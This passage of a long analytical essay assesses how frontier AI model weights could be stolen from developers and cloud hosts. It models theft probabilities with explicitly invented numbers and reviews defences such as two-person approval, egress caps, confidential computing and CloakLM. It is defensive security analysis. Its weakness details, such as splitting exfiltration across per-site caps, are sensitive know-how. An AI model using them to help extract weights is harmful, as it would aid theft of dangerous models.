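Habryka's critic on Twitter said that executives wouldn't make this calculation, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and could send them to prison. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose executives committed fraud over emissions tests and, as far as he could tell, had much less to gain. The Volkswagen case shows that large companies sometimes take such risks, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

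His best argument was that a company building its own AI models would have far more use for Claude's weights than a carmaker would. Google trains Gemini and also runs servers that hold Claude. If Anthropic promised to be secure against corporate espionage in general, it would be strange for that promise to exclude the companies with the strongest motive and the easiest access.

Habryka ended the post with a separate worry, that outsiders could break in through a badly protected host. He understood Microsoft's data center security to be substantially worse than Google's or Amazon's, and guessed that many attackers less capable than a state could already get Claude's weights. He stressed that he was really not confident of this, and he offered no evidence for the ranking. Claude was also not yet running on Azure when he wrote. Still, this worry fits the formula better than the one about executives,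 because it doesn't require the host to be dishonest. If he was right about Microsoft, the move to Azure in June 2026 made those seven Claude models less secure, however good Anthropic's own controls are.

### What RAND would ask of a host

RAND's 2024 measures for SL3 are stricter about cloud computing than the arrangements Habryka described. They call for a reserved network such as AWS GovCloud, machines that aren't shared, guards who don't work for the building's owner, and no access for outside services.

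ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name, so serving Claude from ordinary regions doesn't break Anthropic's policy.

RAND's measures also protect against different thieves. An unshared machine stops another customer's program from reading weights left in a chip's memory. A reserved network gives outsiders fewer ways in. Neither would stop Habryka's executive, because GovCloud belongs to Amazon too. The rule about guards comes closer to stopping the executive, since Larkfield's own guards would have no reason to obey the cloud company. But Larkfield would need them in all eight cloud data centers, and a cloud company would probably refuse to let one customer's guards control rooms that serve thousands of others.

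The ban on outside services would rule out Bedrock altogether, because AWS runs the software there as well as the machines. A developer that followed all of RAND's SL3 measures exactly as written could rent machines from a cloud company but couldn't let that company run the model.

### What current policies require of hosts

Habryka suggested that Anthropic fix its policy by making an explicit exception for major compute providers or, failing that, choosing another word for the people it meant to exempt, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification in the next version. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that he then led the development of that version.

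Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic adopted none of Habryka's suggestions. The current text, version 3.4 from July, doesn't list the attackers that ASL-3 must stop or mention cloud or compute providers. Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its ASL-3 protections, but describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The promise about corporate espionage teams is gone, so a reader can no longer accuse the company of breaking it. The policy also dropped the requirement to document how models meet the standard in a partner's environment.

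Williams and Freund emphasize that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. The hosts may not have lowered theirs either, but the new text makes that harder to check. Under the old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether a named kind of attacker could get in.

The policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. One is to take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. This matches Karnofsky's view of the threat. Habryka's scenario probably falls outside the recommendation, because a theft that an executive plans and staffs is hardly opportunistic.

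For models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, however, developers should aim for security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. According to Anthropic, companies bound by such a regime wouldn't have to guard their weights against one another. If governments or an industry body enforced strict safety rules on Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all host Claude, Anthropic would have no need to guard Claude's weights against them. Without such rules, a developer that followed the recommendation would arguably have to protect its weights from the companies whose machines run them.

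The three hosts have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon among twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. But METR describes these as policies for evaluating and securing each company's own models, so Amazon's may not apply to the copies of Claude on Bedrock, which Amazon did not train. The companies also wrote the policies themselves and adopted them voluntarily, which does not amount to outside enforcement.

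The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's policy, must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. This is the closest the policy comes to a rule about hosts. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work. Anthropic must also describe its security measures and their effectiveness in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It may redact sensitive details about the organizations it works with, and those details could easily include its terms with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

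## Whether each added copy, site or operator adds its own chance of theft

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have machines that hold Claude's weights, so a thief has at least three companies to try. How much a fourth would add to the chance of theft depends on how much of its risk is separate from the risk at the others. A second data center gives a thief a second chance if it has different administrators, software and guards from the first, but not if the same stolen login opens both.

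Reliability engineers call a single fault that disables several parts a common-cause failure. For model weights, this is one fault that defeats the protection of many copies at once, such as a takeover of the account that manages all of a company's servers. A short calculation shows how much the risk of theft depends on such faults. Its probabilities are invented, because nobody has published measured ones.

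### From one site to a hundred

Suppose a developer runs all its data centers as one security domain. Thieves can get the weights in two ways. They can exploit a common-cause failure, which exposes every copy, or they can take a copy from one building by a method that wouldn't work elsewhere, for example by bribing a technician there to remove a drive. The calculation needs three inputs:

- c, the chance of a common-cause failure in a year, here 2 percent
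- s, the chance in a year of a theft specific to one site, here 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000
- K, the number of sites

The developer gets through the year without a theft only if the shared controls hold and every site holds too. The shared controls hold with a chance of 1 − c. Each site holds with a chance of 1 − s, so all of them hold with a chance of 1 − s multiplied by itself K times. If the failures are independent, meaning that none makes another more likely, these chances multiply. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one theft:

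P = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)^K

With one site, P, the chance of theft, is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9999, or 2.0 percent. With 100 sites it is 3.0 percent. The risk rises by only about half because most of it comes from the shared controls, and their chance of failing doesn't depend on the number of sites.

Now suppose the developer still has 100 sites but splits them among four security domains, its own and those of three partner clouds. Each domain has its own 2 percent chance of a common-cause failure, so the formula needs the number of domains, D:

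P = 1 − (1 − c)^D × (1 − s)^K

Even with no new buildings, the chance of a theft nearly triples to 8.7 percent, because a mistake by any of four groups of administrators can now let a thief in.

If three developers each have one domain and one site, the chance that at least one of them has its model stolen is 5.9 percent. That is about twice the chance for one developer with 100 sites in a single domain, but lower than the chance for the developer that uses four domains. In this calculation, an extra developer adds risk mainly because it adds a domain.

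When all the chances are small, there is a shortcut, which is to add them:

P ≈ D × c + K × s

For 100 sites in four domains, the domains contribute 8 percent and the sites 1 percent. The total of 9 percent is close to the exact 8.7 percent.

The same inputs give a rough estimate of how the merger of Larkfield and Dunmore affects the risk of theft. Before the merger, the two companies have four domains and 16 sites between them, and the chance that someone steals at least one of their models is 7.9 percent. If the merged company keeps both models where they are, the chance stays at 7.9 percent. If it retires Dunmore's model and closes Dunmore's data centers, three domains and 12 sites remain, and the chance falls to 6.0 percent. These figures leave out the change in the number of staff with access.

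The formula also has no term for replicas. Larkfield could go from 1,000 to 9,000 replicas in the same 12 buildings without changing the result. If each replica added a one-in-a-million chance of its own, 1,000 replicas would add about 0.1 percentage points and 9,000 would add 0.9. But most thefts that work on one replica would also work on its neighbor, which runs the same software in the same room, so most of the risk to a replica is already included in c or s. A tampered chip in a single server is one exception.

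### When the buildings matter more

The results so far depend on s being very small. If the chance of a site-specific theft is 1 percent a year instead of 0.01 percent, the order changes.

| Arrangement | Domains | Sites | Chance of a theft if s = 0.01% | Chance of a theft if s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, one site | 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| One developer, one domain | 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 64% |
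| One developer, four domains | 4 | 100 | 8.7% | 66% |
| Three developers, one site each | 3 | 3 | 5.9% | 8.7% |

With the higher value of s, the single developer with 100 sites is far more likely to suffer a theft than the three small developers, and splitting its sites among four domains barely changes its risk. The results in the left-hand column would be a reason to reduce the number of operators, while those in the right-hand column would be a reason to close sites.

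The sites in one domain contribute as much risk as its shared controls when K is about c/s. If c is 2 percent, that takes 200 sites when s is 0.01 percent but only two when s is 1 percent. Larkfield, with 12 sites in three domains, is far below the crossover in the first case and well above it in the second. People who agree on the number of sites can therefore disagree about whether it matters if their estimates of s differ.

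Sites also differ, and Jain and colleagues describe training clusters as more uniform than the machines that serve customers. Suppose 90 of the 100 sites in a single domain have an s of 0.01 percent and the other ten have an s of 1 percent. The total chance of theft is 12 percent. Removing the ten bad sites would lower it to 2.9 percent, while removing the 90 good ones would lower it only to 11 percent. This developer would gain much more from finding its ten worst sites than from reducing the number of sites overall.

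The same calculation applies to stray copies. Larkfield's ten forgotten research files are all on one server, so one weak password exposes all ten, and together they add about as much risk as a single bad site. If they were on ten separate laptops, they would count as ten bad sites and, at 1 percent each, would add nearly 10 percentage points to the risk.

### Why shared failures are worse for pumps than for secrets

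Engineers often describe common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It divides the failures of one part into those that affect only that part and those with a cause that takes out every similar part as well. Beta is the shared fraction. In the terms used here,

beta = c ÷ (c + s)

which is 99.5 percent when s is 0.01 percent and 67 percent when s is 1 percent.

The model was developed for machines with spares. Suppose a power plant needs one working pump and installs two, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to start. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail about once in a million attempts. If 1 percent of failures have a shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts, both fail about 11 times in a million, so a beta of only 0.01 makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

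The plant fails only if both pumps fail, but a developer loses its model if any one copy is stolen. For a given level of risk at each site, the developer is therefore better off if that risk comes from causes the sites share. In the first example, each site has about a 2 percent chance of exposure, almost all of it shared, and 100 sites give a 3 percent chance of theft. If the same 2 percent were independent at each site, the chance of theft would be 87 percent. Diversifying suppliers and systems, which is sensible advice for keeping a service running, can therefore make theft more likely.

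In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir noted this conflict in a similar case, the storage of secret keys. A single accident can destroy a key kept in one well-guarded place, but storing copies in several places increases the danger of a breach.

P does not distinguish a year with one stolen model from a year with five, so it leaves out the added harm of shared failures. If five developers all use the same two clouds, one cloud breach could expose all five models. Five thefts at separate developers would be less likely to happen together. A government might accept shared clouds if it worries mainly about any frontier model reaching a criminal group, but might not if it worries about losing its whole industry's lead.

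### Adding people

Nevo's formula for insiders has the same form. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or letting someone else do it, the chance of at least one theft that year is 0.5 percent with 50 people and 22 percent with 2,500. Both headcounts come from the dispute over how many people Anthropic's insider exemption covers, and neither is an actual count.

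Adding these percentages to the ones for sites and domains would count some of the risk twice, because c already includes the risk from people with access, such as a dishonest administrator. If Larkfield has 150 employees with access and a 0.5 percent chance of some other common-cause failure, such as a software flaw, c comes to 2.0 percent. With 2,500 people it would be 23 percent. So a large staff can make a single domain riskier than four domains with small staffs. A company that merges two domains and gives everyone access to the result may reduce its risk only a little.

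The results change sharply if a theft takes two people. RAND's SL3 measures already require several people to approve each new copy of the weights. Shamir's method can similarly split the key that decrypts the weights between several people, so that any two can recover it. The key is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point on the line. Two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key, so a person acting alone learns nothing. Shamir's example was a company whose checks need three signatures, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices.

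If any two willing people can steal the weights but nobody can do it alone, the chance of a theft falls from 22 percent to about 3 percent among 2,500 people, and from 0.5 percent to about 1 in 80,000 among 50 people. Requiring two people reduces the risk by a much larger factor in the small group because a group of 50 is very unlikely to contain a second thief.

Those figures depend on approvers paying attention. If a lone willing thief among the 2,500 could get a careless colleague's approval 10 percent of the time, the chance of a theft would rise from about 3 percent to about 5 percent. If the thief could get it half the time, the chance would be 12 percent, and the rule would lose much of its value. The two-person figure also depends on willing people being able to find each other. The chance is lower than that figure because most employees who wanted to steal the weights would be afraid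 to ask a colleague.

A recruiter could supply the accomplice that an insider needs under a two-person rule. *AI Security Priorities* mentions insider recruitment and schemes in which people get remote jobs by deception. If one organization places or recruits several employees, their decisions are no longer independent, and one thief may already have an accomplice. This coordination matters less where a single thief is enough, so it weakens the two-person rule most.

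A 1 in 10,000 chance of theft per person can't be right for all four of Larkfield's groups: the 30 people who can read the weights, the 100 code-runners, the 20 administrators and the 240 machine-room staff. If it applied to all 390, the total chance would be 3.8 percent. Suppose instead that the chance is 1 in 50,000 for each code-runner, because Larkfield limits how much their programs can output, and 1 in 100,000 for each of the machine-room staff. The total is then 0.9 percent, about the same as for 94 people with full access. Adding ten administrators would increase it as much as adding 100 machine-room staff.

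### Shared suppliers, easy targets and alarms

The four-domain figure of 8.7 percent is calculated as if the domains had no faults in common. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft may all run a model on the same type of chip, with the same driver software, and buy equipment from the same manufacturers. A flaw in the driver could expose all of them. If half of each domain's 2 percent comes from faults that every domain shares, the chance of a theft from 100 sites in four domains is 5.8 percent. If all of it does, the chance is 3.0 percent, the same as for one domain. So the more the clouds have in common, the less risk each additional one adds.

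This assumes that sharing a supplier doesn't make a flaw more likely to be found. But attackers have more reason to spend months looking for a flaw in a driver if it would get them into every cloud, and a state agency might find one that it wouldn't have looked for in a single company's software. That could cancel the reduction in risk from sharing suppliers.

The calculation also treats thefts as random, like equipment breakdowns, but thieves choose where to attack. Suppose Larkfield has two domains that each have a 1 percent chance of failure and a third with a 10 percent chance. If different attackers try all three, the chance that at least one succeeds is 12 percent. If there is only one attacker, who can mount one serious operation and knows which domain is weakest, the chance is 10 percent. Larkfield could then add ten more well-protected domains without changing that figure. The claim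 that security is only as good as the weakest operator's rests on this second calculation. The two approaches give similar answers when one domain is much worse than the rest, and differ most when the domains are equally good. If four domains each have a 2 percent chance of failure, a single attacker with one attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, while the chance that at least one of four separate attackers succeeds is nearly 8 percent.

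More sites can also help the defender, if a thief has to try several of them. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of setting off an alarm that ends the whole operation, and that otherwise the thief moves on to the next site. Without alarms, 100 sites would give the thief a 63 percent chance of success. With alarms, the chance levels off at just under 5 percent, because one will probably end the operation long before the thief has tried every site. Larkfield could improve its odds further with decoys called honeypots, such as a fake weight file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. RAND includes honeypots among its SL3 measures.

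This works only if an alarm at one site protects the others. Within a single domain, the security team that sees the alarm can change passwords everywhere. Protection across domains is less certain. Model developers can't see Bedrock's logs, for example, so an alarm there would help Anthropic's other hosts only if AWS passed on the warning. Each separate attacker would also get their own run of attempts. The alarm also has to sound before the attacker finishes copying the weights, which depends partly on any limit on outgoing data.

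### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

The number of sites and domains is much easier to find out than the chances of theft. Developers and cloud providers presumably know how many they have, but outsiders can't find out precisely.

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because American regulators have collected records of common-cause failures for decades. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates based on events from 2006 to 2020. For one kind of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.07 percent of failure events in a pair of pumps take out both. When the cause is environmental, such as fire, heat or debris, about 3.5 percent do. The fraction varies so much between types of equipment that the researchers recommend separate starting estimates for pumps, valves, strainers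 and generators. This variation is a good reason not to apply a number from one kind of equipment to another, and an even stronger reason not to apply a number from pumps to cloud companies.

The estimates are getting harder to make. The database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues worry that there will soon be too few for meaningful results. They also have no figure yet for faults that affect equipment in two separate reactor units at one plant. Engineers believe the connection is weaker than within a single unit, and a study to estimate it is planned. For model weights, how often one fault would hit two clouds is probably just as important to the results above, but nobody has events from which to estimate it.

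No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, which is some evidence against a very high annual chance of theft. If even one developer had a 64 percent chance of theft each year, the chance of three years without a theft would be less than 5 percent. At 8.7 percent a year, that chance is 76 percent, so the record is no evidence against the lower figure. It is only weak evidence against the 64 percent figure, since some thefts may never become public.

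The closest available estimates of attackers' success are in RAND's 2024 report, which scores each type of attack and attacker from 1 to 5. The scores are rounded expert opinion and don't convert into c or s. They describe one operation against an average technology company with basic security, and a step that only brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as a success. RAND also warns that many attempts together have a higher chance of success than one. If a company faced 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, c would be about 2 percent. If a merged project attracted 40 such attempts, c would nearly double to 3.9 percent with the same defenses, so merging two companies' domains into one would barely reduce the overall chance of theft.

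There is at least some data on how likely a particular person is to betray a secret. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated how long a large conspiracy could stay hidden, using three that became public: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance program, which Edward Snowden exposed; the Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years before exposure, and assumed at least an even chance of a leak by then. The resulting rates run from about 4 in a million per person per year for the surveillance program to about 2.5 in 10,000 for the FBI.

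The invented 1 in 10,000 falls within that range, but the range is too wide to be very useful. With 2,500 people, the lowest rate gives a 1 percent chance of a theft in a year, and the highest gives 46 percent. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts (all 30,000 employees of the surveillance agency, for example), so he regarded the rates as minimums. But he studied only conspiracies that were exposed, and including those that never were would lower the average. The larger problem is that whistleblowers have different motives from engineers who sell a file, and copying two terabytes is harder than talking to a journalist.

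Developers could improve on this with their own records, such as the results of tests in which staff try to steal a decoy. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that they give most evidence about insider defenses to regulators in confidence, because a malicious employee could use the details. It notes that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders. Confidential reporting might let regulators, but not outsiders, replace some of the invented numbers.

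## Whether technical limits can stop a copy or a login from being enough

The calculations above assume that a thief who breaches one site or recruits one employee gets the whole model. A developer can try to prevent this by stopping ordinary logins from reading the weights, or by making it take years to move the weights out of the building. An extra login or building should then add much less risk, but each of the main methods closes only some of the routes to the weights.

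### Working with weights without reading them

Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights, so RAND's SL3 measures have them work through restricted software. Suppose a Larkfield researcher wants to test the model on 500 questions. She sends them to the software, which checks her permissions, runs the questions on a server that holds the weights, records the request and returns only the answers. To adjust the model, she submits training examples, and the adjusted weights stay on the server.

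Under RAND's SL3 measures, the software should also offer only simple operations and use as little outside code as possible, since any extra feature could contain a flaw that exposes the weights.

A restricted interface like this reduces the number of people who could steal the model on their own. Of Larkfield's 150 employees with access, 100 can run code on machines that hold the weights. If they could send only approved requests, none of them could steal the model alone, and neither could an intruder using one of their accounts. That would leave the 30 people who can read the weights, the 20 administrators and perhaps ten engineers who maintain the interface, or about 60 in total. RAND thought such interfaces could ease much of the disagreement about whether to cut access to the low tens of people.

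The interface doesn't protect copies that exist outside it. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers' staff sometimes still keep weights on their own research hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. A technician who removes a drive also bypasses the interface. Where a partner cloud runs the software, as AWS does on Bedrock, the developer's interface doesn't restrict the cloud's own administrators.

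### A second person's approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how its employees get access to model weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

This makes a single stolen account much less useful and hinders at least some of the insiders whom Anthropic had exempted from its ASL-3 promise.

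The second person approves the access, but not everything the employee does with it. An engineer with a good reason to open the weights could get approval and then copy them, unless another control prevented it. An administrator might also be able to weaken the approval system. Anthropic tried to prevent this by requiring extra reviews for some changes to its security code and digital signatures showing who made each change. But in May 2025 it still planned to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some ways around them remained.

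Two-person approval can cover any number of sites if they all use the same system, but it works less well across hosts. Anthropic said its partners must have equivalent controls, including approval for access to model deployments, code review by several people and protection against insiders. At a partner cloud, however, the two people who approve a request may both work for the cloud company. They could stop a dishonest colleague, but perhaps not an executive who gives orders to both of them, which was the main threat in the partner-cloud dispute.

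### How long a capped theft takes

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system that holds weights. Equipment at the edge of the system measures outgoing traffic and slows or blocks anything above the cap. An intruder who can read the weights still has to get them out, which is harder because the file is large.

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. It said that introducing them had forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems. It expected to eventually set the caps low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into most of its other systems. It didn't publish the rate limit it uses.

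By RAND's 2024 figures, a strict cap of 400 kilobytes an hour on outgoing data would let out about 3.5 gigabytes a year. If a model takes up one terabyte and a thief can reduce what must be taken to 100 gigabytes, for example by compressing it, the theft would take about 29 years. But if the developer has 20 sites, each with its own cap, a thief who can reach all of them could take a different part of the file from each and finish in about 1.4 years.

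The same problem arises when the cap applies to people. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a month per account, one dishonest employee would need 100 months to take 100 gigabytes of weights. Fifty employees working together would need two months, as would one intruder who had taken over 50 accounts.

| Cap | Number of separate caps | Time to take 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes an hour per site | 1 | 29 years |
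| 400 kilobytes an hour per site | 20 | 1.4 years |
| 100 bits a second per site | 1 | 254 years |
| 100 bits a second per site | 20 | 13 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month per account | 1 | 8 years and 4 months |
| 1 gigabyte a month per account | 50 | 2 months |

The table includes rows for 100 bits a second because RAND also gives its cap as "about 100 bits per second". Its other figure, 400 kilobytes an hour, is about 890 bits a second, so a system capped at that rate would let a thief copy the weights almost nine times as fast.

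How slow a theft must be depends on how long the model is worth stealing. If its lead over freely available models lasts about a year, a theft that takes 1.4 years is probably not worth the effort. With a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour per site, a developer could have up to 28 sites before a theft would take less than a year. By the same standard, the account limit fails with nine accounts.

The caps therefore have to apply to the total across all copies and accounts. A shared cap is easy to apply to accounts, but inconvenient. If 100 researchers shared a limit of 1 gigabyte a month, each could take out about 10 megabytes, which is plenty for written results but not for detailed records of an experiment. Applying a shared cap to sites requires a system that adds up the traffic from all of them. Larkfield could do this for its own four data centers, but at the other eight it would have to rely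 on the two clouds to enforce the caps and report the traffic.

Serving customers is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each of Larkfield's customers receives about ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A site limited to 400 kilobytes an hour could serve 320 customers, and all 12 sites together could serve fewer than 4,000. Serving a million customers would require sending out 30 gigabytes a day.

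If a thief could disguise stolen data as 1 percent of that traffic, stealing 200 gigabytes (a tenth of Larkfield's two-terabyte model) would take almost two years. With ten million customers, it would take about two months. In that case, the total amount of traffic matters more than the number of sites, and the developer also has to check that outgoing answers came from the model. Strict caps are therefore more practical for research systems and stored copies than for servers that answer the public.

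RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits of this kind. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought developers could introduce them with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt that work. The two camps may have had different systems in mind, since a cap that is reasonable for a storage system could be absurd for a public chatbot. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026) has since weakened the case for egress limits by showing that a thief may need to take out much less data than developers had assumed.

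Network caps don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so Larkfield still needs guards and encrypted disks at each of its 12 sites.

### Running a model on a host that can't read it

Confidential computing addresses the problem of hosts more directly than any of these measures. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because calculating with encrypted numbers is still too slow for large models. Confidential computing confines decryption to a protected part of the hardware.

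Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer could serve a model this way on machines it doesn't control. Pattern Labs is a security company, since renamed Irregular. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the host only the encrypted file.
2. The developer and the host agree on a small program that loads and runs the model. They calculate a fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
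3. The host's server starts the program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The hardware stops everything outside the enclave from reading its memory, including the server's own operating system, and turns off the tools that programmers normally use to look inside a running program.
4. The hardware signs a statement, known as an attestation, that contains the fingerprint of the program that is actually running. It also contains a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the enclave can read.
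5. A separate system that holds the key to the weights checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
6. The program decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

In the partner-cloud dispute, Habryka imagined staff at a host sending a new replica to a machine they had tampered with. With confidential computing, the key system would not release the key unless that machine was running the approved program on genuine hardware. To get the key while running different software, the staff would have to attack the chip itself or forge its signature.

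The host's administrators can therefore no longer read the weights, and a third or fourth cloud adds less risk than before. But some of that risk moves to the key system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the developer uses the cloud's own key service, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run its own key system, which takes considerable skill, or keep the key system offline except when a server needs to load the model. It can also create the keys inside the enclave so that they never leave it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this.

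If someone added malicious code to the program inside the enclave while the developer was building it, the fingerprint would still match, and the code would run with full access to the weights in all of Larkfield's 1,000 replicas. This is the kind of common-cause failure that dominated the earlier calculation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's solution is to let both companies inspect the source code, build the program separately and check that the results are identical. An attacker would then have to compromise the build process at both companies, or hide the malicious code well enough that neither noticed it.

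Confidential computing of this kind protects the weights only while the model is answering requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup can defeat it. It would not protect Larkfield's ten forgotten research files, or the 40 training checkpoints if Larkfield stored them unencrypted.

Confidential computing has strong support among specialists. In 2024 it was one of only two points on which RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly, though RAND described it as "nascent and not production-ready". In *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it the fourth most important measure for improving AI security. Three researchers at Irregular helped write that paper, so it is not entirely independent of the design paper.

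Adoption of confidential computing is harder to judge. VentureBeat reported on a survey by the market research company IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. In that survey, 18 percent of organizations used it in production and 57 percent were testing it. The survey covered organizations in general, many of which probably use it to protect customers' data rather than model weights. Jain and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most AI models still run without confidential computing, partly because it slows responses by about 10 to 20 percent.

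### What a host with physical access can still do

A host that can't read the enclave through software still has physical control of the machine. Jain and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing controls which programs can read a chip's memory but doesn't encrypt the weights stored there, because the chip reads them constantly and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. Someone who attached probes to the chip or got around its built-in software might therefore recover the weights. RAND's SL4 calls for enclaves that also resist physical attacks, and this design resists them only partly.

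The connections between machines can also be exposed. According to Jain and colleagues, NVIDIA's system can protect at most one rack of its new Vera Rubin generation of chips as a unit. If Larkfield spread a replica across several racks, the traffic between them would not have that protection. A single machine without confidential computing would also break the protection. Some older or simpler arrangements don't encrypt the link between a server's main processor and its AI chips, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight".

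The developer also has to rely on the host's assurance that nobody has stolen the secret key the hardware uses to sign its statements, and that the hardware measures programs correctly. The developer can't easily check either. This is a particular problem when the host also designs the protective hardware, as AWS does with its Nitro system. AWS promises in its service terms that its operators have no access, and an outside company has reviewed the design. That is much better than a promise alone, but a design review can't guarantee that every machine follows the design.

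Confidential computing therefore makes theft by a host much harder, but some hosts could still do it. Ordinary administrators no longer can, so thieves need people with rare hardware skills. A cloud company that designs chips could find such people more easily than a criminal gang could.

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM partly to deal with the unencrypted memory. Software for running models normally places the weights in long, orderly stretches of a chip's memory, so someone who copies the raw contents can work out which part of the model each piece belongs to. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the pieces across the memory, and periodically moves them again. It also sends meaningless traffic between the processor and the AI chips to give an eavesdropper more to sort through. The software running the model keeps a map of where everything is, so the model's answers don't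 change.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Acting as the thief, they copied a chip's memory and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes with it. Those 64 megabytes are only 32 pieces of two megabytes each, but they can be arranged in about 10^35 orders. A thief with a better method than trial and error might do much better, and the researchers describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

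They found no measurable slowdown in normal operation. Rearranging the memory took between 1.6 and 3 seconds, which they called negligible if done once every 1,000 steps of the model. That may be optimistic for a busy service. If a step takes 30 milliseconds and the model has to pause during the rearrangement, a 1.6-second pause every 1,000 steps would add about 5 percent to the running time. An operator could rearrange the memory less often, but a thief would then have longer to study each arrangement.

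CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system and the software that divides the machine among customers are trustworthy, because either could reveal the map. It could help protect the weights from another customer on the same machine or a technician with a probe. It would add little protection against a cloud company that controls that software, and none on a service like Bedrock, where the company also runs the program that holds the map.

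### Keeping weights in special hardware

Some researchers want to go further and build devices that never let the weights out. Banks and internet companies already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that store secret keys. A program can use the module to sign or decrypt data but can't retrieve the key. In 2024 RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI as a step toward SL5. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth among the ten most important areas for work.

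A module for weights would be much harder to build than one for keys. A key is a few dozen bytes, while Larkfield's model is two terabytes, and the module would have to do all of the model's arithmetic itself or protect the chips that do. In practice, it would be a sealed AI server. If it worked, Larkfield could put modules in any number of buildings and let any number of people use them, because neither a login nor a stolen module would give anyone the weights. The risk of theft would then depend mostly on the people who manufacture the modules and load the weights into them.

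RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference data centers applies a similar principle to whole buildings. It divides the system into strictly separated sections, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach another, and connects them with data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. For the most important components, engineers use both testing and mathematical proofs to show that the design follows its rules. Every component has only the features it needs, which leaves fewer places for a flaw.

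In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach. It now argues that companies could build these centers with proven technology, though it has only proposed a design and has not tested a finished building. It recommends that developers and governments start with detailed plans and prototypes.

The restrictions would be impractical for most customers. Limited outside connections would be a serious problem for a coding assistant that has to search the web or work on a customer's servers. The software is fixed, so a developer couldn't keep adding features as it does with a public chatbot. Few people can enter the building, so repairs would probably take longer. But a government office that wants to analyze secret documents with one stable model could accept these restrictions.

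A secure center also protects a model only if the model's other copies are equally secure. Suppose Larkfield built one for a government customer and put 20 replicas of its current model there. The other 1,000 replicas would still be running in ordinary data centers, and a thief would go after those. To protect a model this way, Larkfield would have to run a separate model only in the secure center. It would also have to guard that model's training cluster and checkpoints just as closely, because RAND's design protects a model only after training.

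## What the known leaks and break-ins turned on

Most of the probabilities in arguments about weight theft are guesses, and there are hardly any records of actual thefts to check them against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have come to light from then through October 2026. AI companies had several break-ins during those months, but no company reported losing weights.

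The public knows of two leaks of model weights, both apparently by people who had received them legitimately. In a larger number of known cases, an employee or an intruder got something else. Those cases are still useful because someone who wanted the weights might try the same routes.

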